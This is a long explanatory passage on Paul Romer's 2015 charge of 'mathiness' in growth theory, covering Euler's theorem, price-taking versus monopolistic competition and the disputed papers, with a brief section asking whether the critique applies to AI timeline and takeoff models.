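# Mathiness: Paul Romer's charge against growth theory, and whether it applies to AI timeline and takeoff models

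## What Romer meant by mathiness

Mathiness is a term in economics for writing that links words to equations so loosely that the author can make claims the equations do not establish. The American economist Paul Romer introduced the term at a conference in January 2015 and set out the charge that May in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), a five-page article in the *American Economic Review*. He accused economists in his own field, growth theory, by name. One of them, Robert Lucas, had been an adviser on his doctoral dissertation at Chicago, as Charles Jones notes in *Paul Romer* (2019), a survey of the work on growth for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in Digitopoly's *Mathiness* (2015) that economics had not seen such strong language in decades.

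### What a growth model contains

A growth model is a small set of equations for how an economy's output changes over years or decades. At its core sits a production function, a rule that gives the output an economy can make from given amounts of its inputs. The standard model dates from 1956 and Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. It has a single good and two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L:

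Y = F(K, L)

People save a fixed fraction s of output Y, and what they save becomes new capital. The labour force grows at a rate n. Doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, so the whole model can run on quantities per worker. With k for capital per worker, it comes down to one equation:

dk/dt = sF(k, 1) − nk

The term sF(k, 1) is the new capital per worker that saving provides, and nk is the capital needed to equip new workers to the same standard. In the usual case, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Saving eventually provides only enough capital to equip the new workers, so k and output per person stop rising. A country that saves more reaches a higher level of output per person, but its growth still stops. For example, if output varies with the one-third power of capital, doubling the saving rate raises output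 per person by about 41 per cent in the long run.

Actual growth did not stop. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer cited an estimate that an hour's work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century before. Economists account for this growth by adding a multiplier, A, to the model, so that Y = A·F(K, L). They calculate A as a residual, the part of output growth left over after counting the measured inputs. Economists usually call this residual total factor productivity or, more optimistically, technology.

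In his 1990 paper, Romer argued that A consists of ideas, meaning instructions for combining raw materials. He used two terms from public finance to distinguish ideas from other inputs. An input is rival if one producer's use of it prevents everyone else from using it, and nonrival if any number of producers can use it at once. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the economist Dietz Vollrath gives nails as an example of a rival input and blueprints as an example of a nonrival one. An input is excludable to the extent that its owner can keep others from using it. The two properties usually occur together, but not always. Computer code is nonrival, yet encryption or a law against copying can make it excludable. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rival but not excludable in practice, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

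Under price-taking, each buyer and seller treats the market price as given. Under monopolistic competition, many firms each have some power to set the price of their own product. In Romer's version, a firm pays once to design a new good and recovers that cost by charging more than each unit costs to make. Free entry by other firms keeps its profit over the life of the product at zero.

Romer held that a theory of growth through ideas needs monopolistic competition, because price-taking firms have no revenue left over to pay for ideas. Other growth theorists, several of them with ties to Chicago, kept building price-taking models. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer compared the choice between the two approaches to the choice between an earth-centred and a sun-centred solar system, and complained that after more than two decades the two sides "hardly seem to care"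 that they still disagreed.

### The definition

Mathiness mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but Romer's published article says it "leaves ample room for slippage" of two kinds. The first is between natural and formal language, when the text uses a word in its ordinary or established sense but the symbol with that label behaves differently. The second is between theory and evidence, when a statement that holds inside the model is treated as a statement about the world, although nobody has said what to measure.

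In *Illustrating Mathiness*, Romer later offered an example from programming, where the two languages are easier to tell apart. He imagines a program whose English comments describe a method for finding prime numbers. It runs and prints the message "17 is the largest prime." A friend who can read the code reports that it only sorts a list. When someone objects that there is no largest prime, the program's defender replies that the message meant the largest prime on the list, as anyone could have seen from the code. Nothing in the code is wrong, but the reader still comes away believing something false.

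Romer used Solow's treatment of the word "capital" as an example of good practice. In Solow's paper, capital is a variable in a stated equation, which sets its rate of increase equal to the output saved. Romer observed that the word also refers to figures in the national income accounts, and to machines and structures that anyone can go and look at. So a sentence about capital has a definite meaning in the algebra and a matching one in the statistics, and a sceptic can check either. Romer also praised Gary Becker's 1962 theory of wages for using "human capital" in the same way, to mean the skills people acquire through schooling and training.

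The example is less clear-cut than Romer made it sound. In *Beware 'mathiness'* (2015), the columnist John Kay compared capital with temperature and national income. Every careful person with a good thermometer will get the same temperature reading, and trained officials working from the same observations will roughly agree on national income, but the measurement of capital has always been more contentious. Solow and the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson fought over it half a century ago, and Kay says Solow won because he was precise about what his models contained and which data were relevant to them.

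Noah Smith, another economist, pressed a harder objection. He wrote that fitting Solow's model to data leaves a big residual, A. Economists can separate human capital from it, but human capital is not obviously measurable either, and Smith saw no huge difference between these terms and the ones Romer was attacking. Bradford DeLong quoted him and replied in Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations* that Solow's model is valuable mostly for showing that accumulating machines and buildings cannot account for modern growth. That seems a good defence of Solow, for whom a large unexplained A was the finding. It is a weaker defence of anyone who treats A as a stock of ideas with its own law of motion, because they need to explain how to measure that stock.

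### The accused papers

Romer brought the charge against four papers that he read as defences of price-taking, and a much milder complaint against a fifth, on wealth.

- Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott (2010) add an input called "location" to production. Romer objected that it has no unit and refers to nothing a person could observe.
- Michele Boldrin and David Levine (2008) call innovation "perfectly competitive", although the innovator in their model starts out as the only seller of the new good.
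- Robert Lucas (2009) states in words that knowledge embodied in books, blueprints or machines cannot by itself sustain growth. Romer answered that whole families of growth models are counterexamples.
- Lucas and Benjamin Moll (2014) describe two versions of their model as "observationally equivalent", where Romer calculated that an observer measuring growth would see a marked difference.
- Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman (2014) present their data, in Romer's view, with admirable clarity. He regretted only that they gave less detail on the theory behind their formula for the ratio of wealth to income.

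### What Romer did not mean

Many readers took the article for a complaint they already had. Romer's *Mathiness and Academic Identity* is a blog post built around six true-or-false statements of his supposed views, and he marks every one of them false. (The sixth is that he is angry. He says he is worried.)

A mathematical error is not mathiness. In the article, Romer mentions a faulty step in a proof by Lucas, where a fraction must be less than one but another expression on the same page makes it greater than one. He adds that anyone who does mathematics knows how easily this happens. He was bothered instead that no colleague, referee or editor had caught the error.

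Romer did not object to abstraction either, even of an extreme kind. His complaint was about what comes after the assumptions, a style that lets authors persuade readers, and themselves, of "conclusions that do not follow by the rules of logic". Lucas's 2009 model assumes that everything anyone will ever know is already known by some person alive today, and Romer thought this a reasonable assumption to investigate. He had abandoned his own first growth model and was still glad to have worked through its logic. Solow took a similar position at the start of his 1956 paper, where he remarked that all theory rests on assumptions that are "not quite true" and asked for realism only in those on which the results sensitively depend.

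Romer also wanted economists to use more mathematics, and did not object to even its most formal kinds. He held up Gérard Debreu, the theorist of general equilibrium, and the Bourbaki school of pure mathematicians as models of precision. An exchange with Vollrath led him to qualify this view. In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer proposed that economists presume a paper needs no mathematical theory unless its author shows otherwise, and that they reject any mathematics too opaque for a reader to spot-check against the words. Vollrath had been complaining about "decorative math", extra notation that changes none of a paper's conclusions. In the excerpts that the think tank Bruegel collected in *Mathiness in economics*, Vollrath himself says that this is not what Romer meant by mathiness.

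The economist David Andolfatto, in *In after mathiness of discontent* (2015), called the clarification a softening of Romer's original position. He may be right about the tone, but there was little to soften on two of the points most often misread, because Romer had already excused honest errors in the article and specified that the politics he alleged was academic.

Romer was not consistent about whether mathiness requires an intention to mislead. The 2015 definition describes the text, not the author's state of mind, and the remark about authors persuading themselves suggests that some are sincere. But in a later set of rules, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Some thoughts about economic exposition in math and words* (2018), he wrote that "the deep problem is intent, not ability or skill". The blog's author doubted this, suspecting that many unclear writers lack the time or skill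 to do better. The definition is more useful without the later rule, because readers can check whether a word matches a symbol but can only guess at why a mismatch occurred.

### Academic politics and national politics

In the popular account, mathiness is the use of math to disguise ideology. Kay defined it as the use of symbols and data to give "an appearance of scientific content to ideological preconceptions". DeLong described economists who restrict their models in advance to guarantee a particular political result, then hide the restriction under irrelevant algebra. This account appealed to many people who dislike free-market economics.

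Romer rejected it, at least for the present day. By politics he meant a way of conducting arguments. In *Recapping*, he contrasts the norms of politics, where people protect a reputation for winning, never admit error and put loyalty to the team first, with those of science, where people correct a published mistake even when a friend made it. Academic politics applies the political norms within a university discipline, to protect the standing and cohesion of a group of scholars. In this case, price-taking marked membership of the group. Romer wrote that his own move to monopolistic competition was like a member of one Los Angeles street gang putting on the colours of another. He did not think the outcome of the dispute would affect any government decision, or that his opponents thought it would.

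Romer did see some historical basis for the popular account. George Stigler and Milton Friedman, the leading Chicago economists of an earlier generation, had opposed the theory of monopolistic competition because they thought it could sway national policy, and Romer thought their successors' hostility was left over from that fight. DeLong's reading therefore fits Romer's view of Stigler rather well but fits his view of the 2015 dispute badly. The political economist Matthew Watson likewise warned critics of free-market economics that they would find no ally in Romer, whose remedy was to restate orthodox scientific method.

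Even in its academic sense, the political charge has weaker evidence behind it than the textual one. Romer inferred it largely from the fact that two camps had failed to converge, which he took as a sign that somebody had abandoned the norms of science. Watson objected that economists may keep disagreeing because they want different things from economic institutions. Disagreement can also last because the available data cannot settle it. Gans found this part of the case murky and suspected that outside macroeconomics the cause was competition for space in the top journals, which rewards big claims over careful details. Romer also counted anonymous attacks on his motives as confirmation, but a public accusation against famous people would probably draw such attacks whether or not it was true.

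### Why ask this of AI forecasts

A timeline model gives a probability distribution for the date when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated capability, and a takeoff model describes how fast AI improves once it does much of the research that improves it. Some takeoff models borrow their central equation from the growth theory that Romer helped to build. In their version, research effort improves software, which takes the place of the growth economist's A. Most people see only the forecast date and never read the equations or the code, so they are in much the same position as the reader who trusted the comments in Romer's prime-number program. Terms like "software level" and "research taste" need a role in an equation and something to measure, both of which Solow gave to "capital". The practical stakes may also be higher than they were in 2015. Romer believed that no political decision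 depended on how economists model growth, but an estimate of when AI will arrive is clearly useful to anyone deciding how fast to build it or how strictly to regulate it.

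## Why a theory of ideas conflicts with price-taking

Romer's claim that price-taking firms have nothing left over to pay for ideas rests on a short proof.

### The replication argument

The proof starts from a thought experiment about copying. The textbook chapter *The Engine of Growth* points out that Apple's founders, Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, could double their production of personal computers with twice as many circuits and a larger garage, without inventing the computer again. Vollrath's *Market Power versus Price-taking in Economic Growth* applies the same reasoning to a perfect replica of the Earth. Two Earths would produce twice as much as one, using the same ideas.

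So doubling all the rival inputs while holding A, the stock of ideas, fixed doubles output. This is constant returns to scale, as in Solow's model, but only in the rival inputs. Doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output.

The proof also depends on what firms pay for their inputs. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. A price-taking firm keeps hiring as long as another worker adds output worth more than the wage and stops when the two are equal, so workers earn the marginal product of labour. Capital earns its marginal product for the same reason.

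A theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler then gives the total bill. Hold A fixed and write constant returns as F(cK, cL) = cF(K, L), for any multiple c. Differentiate both sides with respect to c, set c equal to 1, and the result is:

K × (marginal product of capital) + L × (marginal product of labour) = F(K, L)

Payments to capital and labour use up the whole of output. For example, take the production function

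Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

with A = 2, K = 27 and L = 64. The cube root of 27 is 3, and 64 to the power two-thirds is 16, so output is 2 × 3 × 16 = 96. One more unit of capital would add about 1.19 to output, so the 27 units earn 32. One more worker would add 1, so the 64 workers earn 64. That makes 96, and the owners of ideas get 0.

If somebody doubles A to 4, output rises to 192, but capital gets 64 and labour gets 128, so there is still nothing left for the person who doubled output. Firms could not pay ideas their marginal product as well. At A = 2 that would cost another 96, bringing total payments to twice what the economy produces.

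Romer recalled in *Euler's Theorem Denialism*, a blog post from the mathiness dispute, that the economist Karl Shell had already used this argument in the late 1960s.

### Pick two

Vollrath put the conflict in a form that needs no calculus. In the post that Equitable Growth excerpted, he lists three statements that a growth theorist might want to make:

- Output has constant returns to scale in rival inputs.
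- Nonrival inputs receive some portion of output.
- Rival inputs receive their marginal product.

Euler's theorem rules out holding all three, so Vollrath advises picking two. Romer accepts constant returns because of the replication argument, and he takes it as a fact that some people earn money from ideas, so he must conclude that capital and labour earn less than their marginal products. In the example above, suppose firms charge a third more than the cost of the last unit they make. Capital then gets 24 and labour 48, three-quarters of what they had before, and the remaining 24 can go to the owners of ideas.

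Romer adopted this trilemma in *The Assumptions in Growth Theory*, calling it "crystal clear". Among Romer's opponents, Vollrath reads McGrattan and Prescott as giving up constant returns, because a firm cannot simply double their extra input, location. He reads Lucas, and Boldrin and Levine, as giving up payment for ideas.

### The two ways out

The older way to reconcile a theory of ideas with price-taking, called external increasing returns, comes from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall. Each firm's output depends on the inputs it controls, x, and on the whole industry's inputs, X, so a firm produces g(X)f(x). The term g(X) is a benefit that each firm gets free from the others, such as know-how that spreads through an industrial town. Since nobody can charge for that benefit, payments for rival inputs can use up all of output, and firms can still be price-takers.

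Romer had used the approach in his doctoral thesis, and Lucas was still using it in 2009. Romer's objection is that it requires ideas to be 0% excludable, which means no firm can keep an idea secret or profit from it. Firms then have no reason to look for new ideas or to carry existing ones to a new country, so discovery and diffusion "have to happen by accident". The term g(X) also doesn't specify whether the free benefit reaches across a room, a city or the world.

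The other way to resolve the conflict is to assume monopolistic competition, in which an idea can be partly excludable. Its owner earns something from it, though usually less than it is worth to everyone else, and so has a motive both to discover it and to spread it.

Romer thought the choice mattered because of scale. In 1970 nobody had a mobile phone, and by 2015 the world had more than six billion of them. He worked out an example in which each unit of phone service costs the same to supply however much firms supply, and the amount each person buys falls with the square of the price. Let N be the number of people in the market and m the markup, the price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit. The surplus, meaning the benefit to buyers and sellers together after production costs, is:

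S = ((2m − 1) / m²) × N

With no markup (m = 1), the surplus is N. If a monopolist doubles the price (m = 2), the surplus falls to 0.75N. This loss is small compared with the effect of market size, since the surplus grows 10⁸-fold when the market grows from a village of 10² people to a connected world of 10¹⁰.

Romer picked convenient values, and with others the effect is smaller. Romer's online *Appendix* derives the general formula, in which the surplus grows as a power of N, with an exponent that depends on how demand and cost respond to quantity. With the same demand curve but steeply rising costs, the exponent can fall towards one half. Even then, the surplus is at least ten thousand times as large in the larger market.

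In the simple version, a villager and a citizen of the connected world each gain the same surplus from a phone. The total surplus matters because somebody has to design the phone once, and the design costs no more for ten billion users than for a hundred. At a markup of 2, sellers' profit is N/4, which is 25 in the village and 2.5 billion in the large market. With no markup, profit is zero in both, and nobody can recover the cost of the design. The markup reduces the surplus by a quarter, but without it the phone might never be designed, and then there would be no surplus.

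In his article, Romer calls the differences between price-taking and price-setting "relatively minor" compared with nonrivalry. He was bothered that the stalemate over pricing had made other economists slower to take up the more important idea.

### Boldrin and Levine's first copy

Boldrin and Levine argued that the conflict rests on a false picture of ideas, because nobody buys or sells an idea as such. Reason's *Creation Myths* (2003) quotes their claim that only ideas "embodied in people, machines or goods" have economic value, and those people, machines and goods are as rival as anything else. Calculus, for example, is worth money because particular engineers have learned it. Even copying the wheel took time, since an imitator had to look at the first one and learn to carve another.

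Standard theory treats invention and copying as one process, with a huge initial cost followed by free copies. Boldrin and Levine treat them as two processes: invention, which is expensive and happens once, and copying, which is ordinary production where the number of existing copies limits how many new ones people can make.

*Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine 2005), an earlier version of the article Romer attacked, sets this out in a simple model. An innovator spends C to create a single copy of, say, a song. In each period, owners listen to their copies, and each copy also becomes β copies in the next period, where β > 1. After t periods there are β^t copies. The innovator has no patent or copyright, and every buyer can start competing immediately.

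The price of using a copy for one period is u′(β^t), the value to listeners of one more copy when β^t already exist. It falls as copies spread. But whoever buys the first copy also acquires all the copies that will descend from it, so the first copy sells for the value of the whole stream:

q₀ = Σ (βδ)^t u′(β^t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here δ is the discount factor, the present value of receiving 1 a period later. The innovator goes ahead if q₀ is at least C. Boldrin and Levine call this income a competitive rent, a payment for something naturally scarce. They say price equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) only when producers can make more, and on the first day nobody can make a second copy.

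Whether fast copying destroys this income depends on demand. Suppose the first period's use sells for 1 and δ is 0.9. If doubling the number of copies halves the price, revenue stays at 1 in every period and the first copy is worth 10, however fast people copy. If doubling the number cuts the price to a quarter, the first copy is worth about 1.8 when copies double each period and only 1.1 when they multiply tenfold. If doubling the number cuts the price by less than half, faster copying makes the first copy more valuable. New technology can also lower C. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002.

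Boldrin and Levine conceded that if copying becomes so quick that the first period shrinks to almost nothing, the guaranteed part of the reward shrinks with it. They also conceded that some ideas of marginal social value will not get made, because competition gives the innovator only part of what an idea is worth. The economist Benjamin Klein and two co-authors thought the problem was larger. They called the favourable kind of demand an arbitrary assumption, and asked why record companies did not price CDs as low as possible if it held. Boldrin and Levine answered that real companies face production costs and capacity limits, so their prices do not show what demand would look like without those constraints.

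They drew their evidence from markets with weak legal protection. In the nineteenth century, English authors had no copyright in the United States, yet American publishers paid them for early copies, sometimes more than the authors earned in royalties at home. *A Christmas Carol* sold for six cents in America and about two dollars and fifty cents in England. In 2002 the software company Red Hat sold a version of the free Linux operating system for $59.95 while a rival legally sold the same software for $16.00, and Red Hat sold far more.

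These cases show people innovating, or paying innovators, without a legal monopoly, but they are weaker evidence for price-taking. The English authors wrote for a home market that had copyright, and American publishers paid them for a head start, which Boldrin and Levine themselves count as a degree of monopoly power. Red Hat later decided it was not selling enough copies, gave that product away, and charged between $349 and $2,499 a year for a version with support. Customers with a fault would rather call the people who wrote the software than the people who copied it, and no price-taking firm would have that advantage.

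### Is an embodied idea rival?

In *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (Growth Economics Blog, 2015), Vollrath argues that Boldrin and Levine confused rivalry with excludability. When someone learns to solve differential equations, nobody else gets worse at it, so the skill is nonrival. It is excludable because it is hard to acquire. On this view, any mathiness in their paper lies in using the word "rival" for what their mathematics treats as excludable.

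Vollrath's sporting example is less convincing. He says Usain Bolt's ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds is nonrival because another sprinter could match it without taking anything from Bolt. A commenter replied that the second sprinter would gain nothing from Bolt either, and would have to do all the training again. By that standard apples are nonrival, since two farmers can each grow one. Vollrath answered that the apple is rival but its flavour is not. That keeps the definition consistent, but the commenter had a point about its usefulness. Nonrivalry is interesting because it lets people skip work that somebody else has already done, and the second sprinter still has to do all the training.

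Romer had less patience with the argument from embodiment. He expected price-taking theorists to say that nonrival ideas don't exist as an input, because an idea produces nothing without a reader's skill. By the same reasoning, he wrote, land doesn't exist, because it grows nothing without labour.

Romer's charge of mathiness concerned the model's first period, when the innovator is the only seller. She could gain by restricting supply, but Boldrin and Levine assume that she takes the price as given. He quotes their admission in the 2008 version that this "may be a source of misunderstanding". They also acknowledge in the 2005 version that no innovator can be a price-taker before innovating, and that the model is one of perfect competition only afterwards, so the perfect competition in the title does not cover the decision to innovate.

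Romer and Vollrath agree that Boldrin and Levine give up payment for ideas: the money goes to the first copy, a scarce rival good, and the idea in it earns nothing separately. Romer added that Boldrin and Levine also claim to drop the rule that rival inputs earn their marginal product because, they say, capacity is limited. The model works without that claim. If the scarce copy counts as an input, it earns the rent, and Euler's theorem holds.

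### Andolfatto's counterexample

David Andolfatto, then a vice president at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, went further and said that Romer was wrong on a technical level. Andolfatto claimed to have published a model that combines price-taking with nonrival ideas that are partly excludable because people must pay to acquire them.

*Technology Diffusion and Aggregate Dynamics* (Andolfatto and MacDonald, 1998) explains growth and fluctuations by the discovery and spread of new technologies, using a model estimated on post-war American data. In the model, people spend effort either on innovating or on learning what others have found. Andolfatto described an extension on his blog in which a discovery spreads quickly among a small group of firms, but one still large enough for each firm to take the price as given. Those firms earn profits while the rest try to catch up, so adoption starts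 slowly, speeds up and levels off. Andolfatto said Romer's model ignores this pattern.

Romer replied in his post on Euler's theorem that no model can do this, and he compared the claim to a physicist announcing a perpetual motion machine. Andolfatto and MacDonald openly assume constant returns in rival inputs, so they could not avoid his objection by denying replication.

In the comments under his own post, Andolfatto recalled thinking of the ideas as nonrival "yet embodied in people", which helps to explain how both men could be so sure. If the ideas in the economy that produces 96 are in the workers' heads, and each worker had to spend time learning them, then a trained worker must do the work of about 2.8 untrained ones to produce the same output. Total wages are still 64, but an untrained worker hired into this economy would earn only about 0.35, against 1 for a trained colleague. At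 that rate, about 23 of the 64 pays for the workers' raw time, and the other 41 is a return on what they know. Every firm takes prices as given and Euler's theorem holds, yet more than a third of output is a return on knowledge.

For knowledge that each user has to learn at a cost, much of the argument over which of Vollrath's statements to drop is about how to classify the same pay. If the rival input is an hour of a trained worker's time, that hour earns its full marginal product and the idea by itself earns nothing. Vollrath instead divides his university salary into a payment for his time and a rent on his ability to teach graduate macroeconomics, and concludes that his time earns less than its marginal product.

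That defence does not cover knowledge that a firm can use without each worker learning it again, such as the formula for a drug. When a commenter, David, pressed Vollrath to admit that price-taking models were valid, Vollrath agreed they could make sense for ideas that are naturally hard to copy. But some ideas are easy to copy and still earn their owners money, so he thought nobody could model a whole economy that way.

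### Logic, evidence and taste

The economist Robert Waldmann examined how much of Romer's case was pure logic. He noted that Euler's theorem is mathematics, whereas the second law of thermodynamics is a hypothesis that one working perpetual motion machine would refute. He also defended the remark about capacity. When a factory is at its absolute limit, adding a worker doesn't change output but losing one reduces it, so the marginal product is not defined there.

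Waldmann sketched a model in which many people have the same invention at the same moment, an assumption he cheerfully called crazy. Each is too small to affect the price, and together they can make at most two units. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and buyers will pay 3 for it. Under price-taking, everyone produces at full capacity and makes a profit of 2 per unit.

In *Reactions to "Denialism"*, Romer answered that his claim was conditional. If an economist assumes a competitive equilibrium, which by definition includes firms that maximise profit, then Euler's theorem applies. Anyone who prefers other assumptions can state them and see what follows. Waldmann accepted the point about profit and apologised for an "incorrect quibble". Romer did not address the capacity example directly, but told readers with similar intuitions about rents to work through the proof themselves.

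The proof covers this case. If the limit comes from something rival, such as the inventors' time or a single prototype, the profit is what that scarce thing earns. Otherwise, doubling all the rival inputs would not double output, and the model has dropped constant returns. So Romer was right about the logic. His opponents could describe economies in which innovators make money under price-taking, but only by having them earn it from something rival or by giving up one of the other two statements.

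Logic cannot show that those economies are unrealistic, and in 2003 Romer had appealed to facts about the drug industry instead. He told Reason that one could choose assumptions to make Boldrin and Levine's account of drug sales "all logically consistent", but that those assumptions were wildly at odds with the facts of the industry. A generic manufacturer could buy one pill, analyse it and copy it. The paper that a valuable formula is written on is rival, but it costs so little that a theorist can reasonably ignore it. Boldrin and Levine thought that even a tiny amount of rivalry could overturn the standard results. Lucas said in the same article that their theory was worked out correctly and that the issue was where it applied. He thought it fitted music fairly well but doubted that it fitted drugs, which cost millions to develop.

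This part of the disagreement is empirical, and the answer probably differs by industry. It would help to have data on how long copying takes, what it costs, and how much of an innovator's income depends on legal protection. Boldrin and Levine later cited several studies as a sign that patents have little effect on innovation. If they are right, that would count against strong patents, but it would not show that firms are price-takers, because a firm without a patent can still have a head start or a trusted name.

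Each side also accused the other of choosing a model that ruled out the important question. In an interview excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Rent-Seeking, Price-Taking Competition, Paul Romer, and the History of Economic Thought* (2015), Romer said that economists who exclude monopoly profits from ideas on principle cannot ask about those profits. Boldrin and Levine had complained that economists who assume innovation needs monopoly cannot see innovation happening under competition. Both complaints are fair, but Vollrath's position between them seems the most sensible. He thought Romer had overstated the need for monopoly, because Romer's theory requires only that the owners of ideas earn something, which they may do even when a few rivals can all do the same difficult thing.

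Andolfatto saw price-taking as just one rule for setting prices. He thought monopolistic competition had an awkward rule of its own, since it usually makes a firm charge every customer the same price per unit, whereas real shops give quantity discounts. He said that he and MacDonald had used price-taking because it was easier, and he doubted that giving each inventor a short-lived monopoly would have changed their main results. Economists could check that by solving the model both ways, and Andolfatto agreed that the question would be interesting to explore.

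## Where words and equations came apart in the accused papers

Romer picked most of these papers because he dislikes price-taking, but his charge of mathiness is about how they were written. He did not count the slip in a proof in Lucas's 2009 article "Ideas and Growth" as mathiness. That slip can be seen without any interpretation, because two lines of algebra contradict each other.

In the four cases below, the algebra is mostly correct, and the problems are in the surrounding text. In *Paul Romer on Mathiness* (Noahpinion, 2015), Noah Smith called Romer's list "a pretty loose collection of criticisms" because hand-waving, dubious definitions, bad assumptions and mathematical errors are different things. His objection is fair, and the cases also vary considerably in strength.

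### McGrattan and Prescott's "location"

In official statistics, the foreign subsidiaries of American companies earned an after-tax return of 9.4 per cent a year between 1982 and 2006, while the American subsidiaries of foreign companies earned 3.2 per cent. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott (2008), in *Technology Capital and the U.S. Current Account*, the working-paper version of the article Romer attacked, attributed over 60 per cent of this gap to investments that the statisticians miss. A company that has built up a brand or a patent at home can also use it abroad and earn profits there without any recorded investment. McGrattan and Prescott call this kind of know-how technology capital.

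In their model a country has N locations, and its companies own M technologies. Each company can run one store per location, so Walmart and Home Depot may both have a store in the same place, but neither can have two. A store that uses z units of everything else (labour, machines, know-how specific to the store) produces Az^(1−φ), where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra unit of z add less than the one before. The country gets the most output by running every technology in every location and sharing the other inputs, Z in total, equally among the NM stores:

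Y = NM × A(Z/NM)^(1−φ) = A(NM)^φ Z^(1−φ)

This equation allows ideas to earn income in a theory with price-taking. Doubling M and Z doubles output, so by Euler's theorem the payments to technology capital and to the other inputs add up to the country's entire output. Location earns nothing, even though having more of it would raise output. Its marginal product times its quantity is φY, the same amount that the owners of technology capital receive. This account of how ideas earn income therefore depends heavily on what location is.

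Romer objected to the word "location" as well as to its lack of any unit of measurement. The word already had precise meanings in theories of product differentiation and economic geography, but McGrattan and Prescott use different equations, and neither meaning carries over. They assume that the number of locations is proportional to the number of residents. Romer asked how more residents could raise output if none of them worked, and whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old. In the equation, both add the same amount. With φ at 0.1, for example, 10 per cent more residents would raise output by about 1 per cent even if all the added residents were retired.

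The two economists gave a reason for the assumption in a 2009 companion article, which Romer quotes in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*: "locations correspond to markets and some measure of people defines a market". This reason doesn't fit the model, in which price-taking firms all make a single good that they can ship freely anywhere in the world. A bigger town can support more shops, but in the model the number of customers living near a store gives no reason to limit the number of stores.

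Some of Romer's other complaints are weaker. He argued in the same post that Walmart must need a separate unit of technology capital for every location, which would give it more than 300 million units. He also called it gibberish to define one unit as a set of technologies. This looks like a misreading. In the 2008 version, Walmart's brand is one technology that is used in all N locations at once, which is the point of the concept, and two units would be two brands.

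The missing unit also does less harm than it seems to. If N were multiplied by a thousand in every country, a suitably smaller A would cancel the change, so nobody has to count locations. The model needs only the relative numbers of locations across countries and over time, which McGrattan and Prescott take from population figures. N is therefore based on data, but without a reason to think that population measures locations. That gap could affect the results, because McGrattan and Prescott attribute much of the recent decline in the American trade balance to slower population growth in the countries where American companies invest. Population enters their model twice, as workers and as locations, and a reader would want to know how much of the result comes from the locations.

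When Smith compared location with human capital, Romer answered that no map is perfect but some are far worse than others. He offered to bet $10,000 that location would never lead to a revision of the official American statistics, and he let anyone who thought the concept was on a par with Solow's or Becker's name the odds. The bet is a fair test of whether the concept is useful but a poor test of mathiness, since statisticians ignore many well-defined variables.

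### Lucas on books and blueprints

In the sentence Romer attacked, Lucas granted that economists can include books, blueprints and machines in a growth model as capital, but added that "doing so does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth".

This is true of the kind of capital in Solow's model, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Romer named two families of models where it is false. In one, firms keep inventing new kinds of capital good. Suppose output is the sum of the square roots of the quantities of each kind of machine. A hundred machines of a single kind produce 10, but twenty-five machines of each of four kinds produce 20. Returns diminish as firms add more of the same machine, but not when they add a new kind, so growth can continue as long as firms keep inventing. In the other family, called quality ladders, better machines keep replacing worse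 ones.

Andolfatto thought the dispute was about wording, not mathematics. He suggested replacing "by itself" with "necessarily" and asked whether that would settle it. Lucas had opened the article by calling the existing theories interesting and grounded in real features of the economy, though not central in his view, so he does not seem to have been trying to banish them. Andolfatto would have preferred Romer to attack the logic of Lucas's model or its ability to explain data.

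The amendment also changes the substance of Lucas's argument. Romer pointed out in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters* that under the corrected claim, adding books may sustain growth or leave it unchanged. In Lucas's model, knowledge is in people's heads, and younger workers learn from older ones. He could safely leave out blueprints if they could not sustain growth, but because the corrected claim allows that they might, he needs to explain why he omits them.

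Romer also claimed that Lucas wrote the sentence to hide a problem in his own mathematics. Nothing in the sentence suggests this, and Lucas may have been thinking of capital as Solow defined it. The fault also seems fairly small. The economist Chris House argues, in one of the replies Bruegel collected, that sloppiness about a paper's central features needs fixing, but sloppiness about a side issue does little harm and may spare the reader a long digression. Lucas's remark was about other people's models, and the growth in his own model does not depend on it.

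### Lucas and Moll's "observationally equivalent"

Romer devoted the most space to that article's successor, *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014). It describes an economy in which people differ only in productivity. Each person divides the day between producing goods and looking for better ideas. They look by meeting other people at random, and anyone who meets a more productive person adopts that person's productivity. This copying produces growth.

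If people could only copy one another, growth would stop once everybody had caught up with the most productive person. To keep growth going, Lucas and Moll assume that the initial distribution of productivity has a Pareto tail, so some people start above any given level, and their share falls as a fixed power of that level. They admit that, taken literally, this means "all knowledge already exists at time 0". For readers who find that hard to accept, they offer an alternative they call "observationally equivalent", in which initial knowledge has an upper limit and new ideas reach people from an outside source at a rate β, which can be arbitrarily low.

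Economists normally call two models observationally equivalent when no data could distinguish them. Lucas and Moll use the phrase to mean that the two versions of their model behave the same way as time goes to infinity, but they explain this only eighteen pages later. Their proof of this long-run equivalence is correct. If the outside ideas have a Pareto tail, long-run growth does not depend on β as long as β is above zero.

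The difficulty is that two quantities are heading for extreme values together, and the answer depends on which gets there first. A made-up function with the same feature shows how. Let growth in year T be

g = 2% × (1 − exp(−bT))

where b is the rate at which new ideas arrive. Fix b at any positive number and let T grow without limit, and g goes to 2 per cent. Fix T and let b shrink towards zero, and g goes to 0. At T = 300 and b = 0.001, it is about 0.5 per cent. No single number describes an economy with a very distant date and a very low arrival rate.

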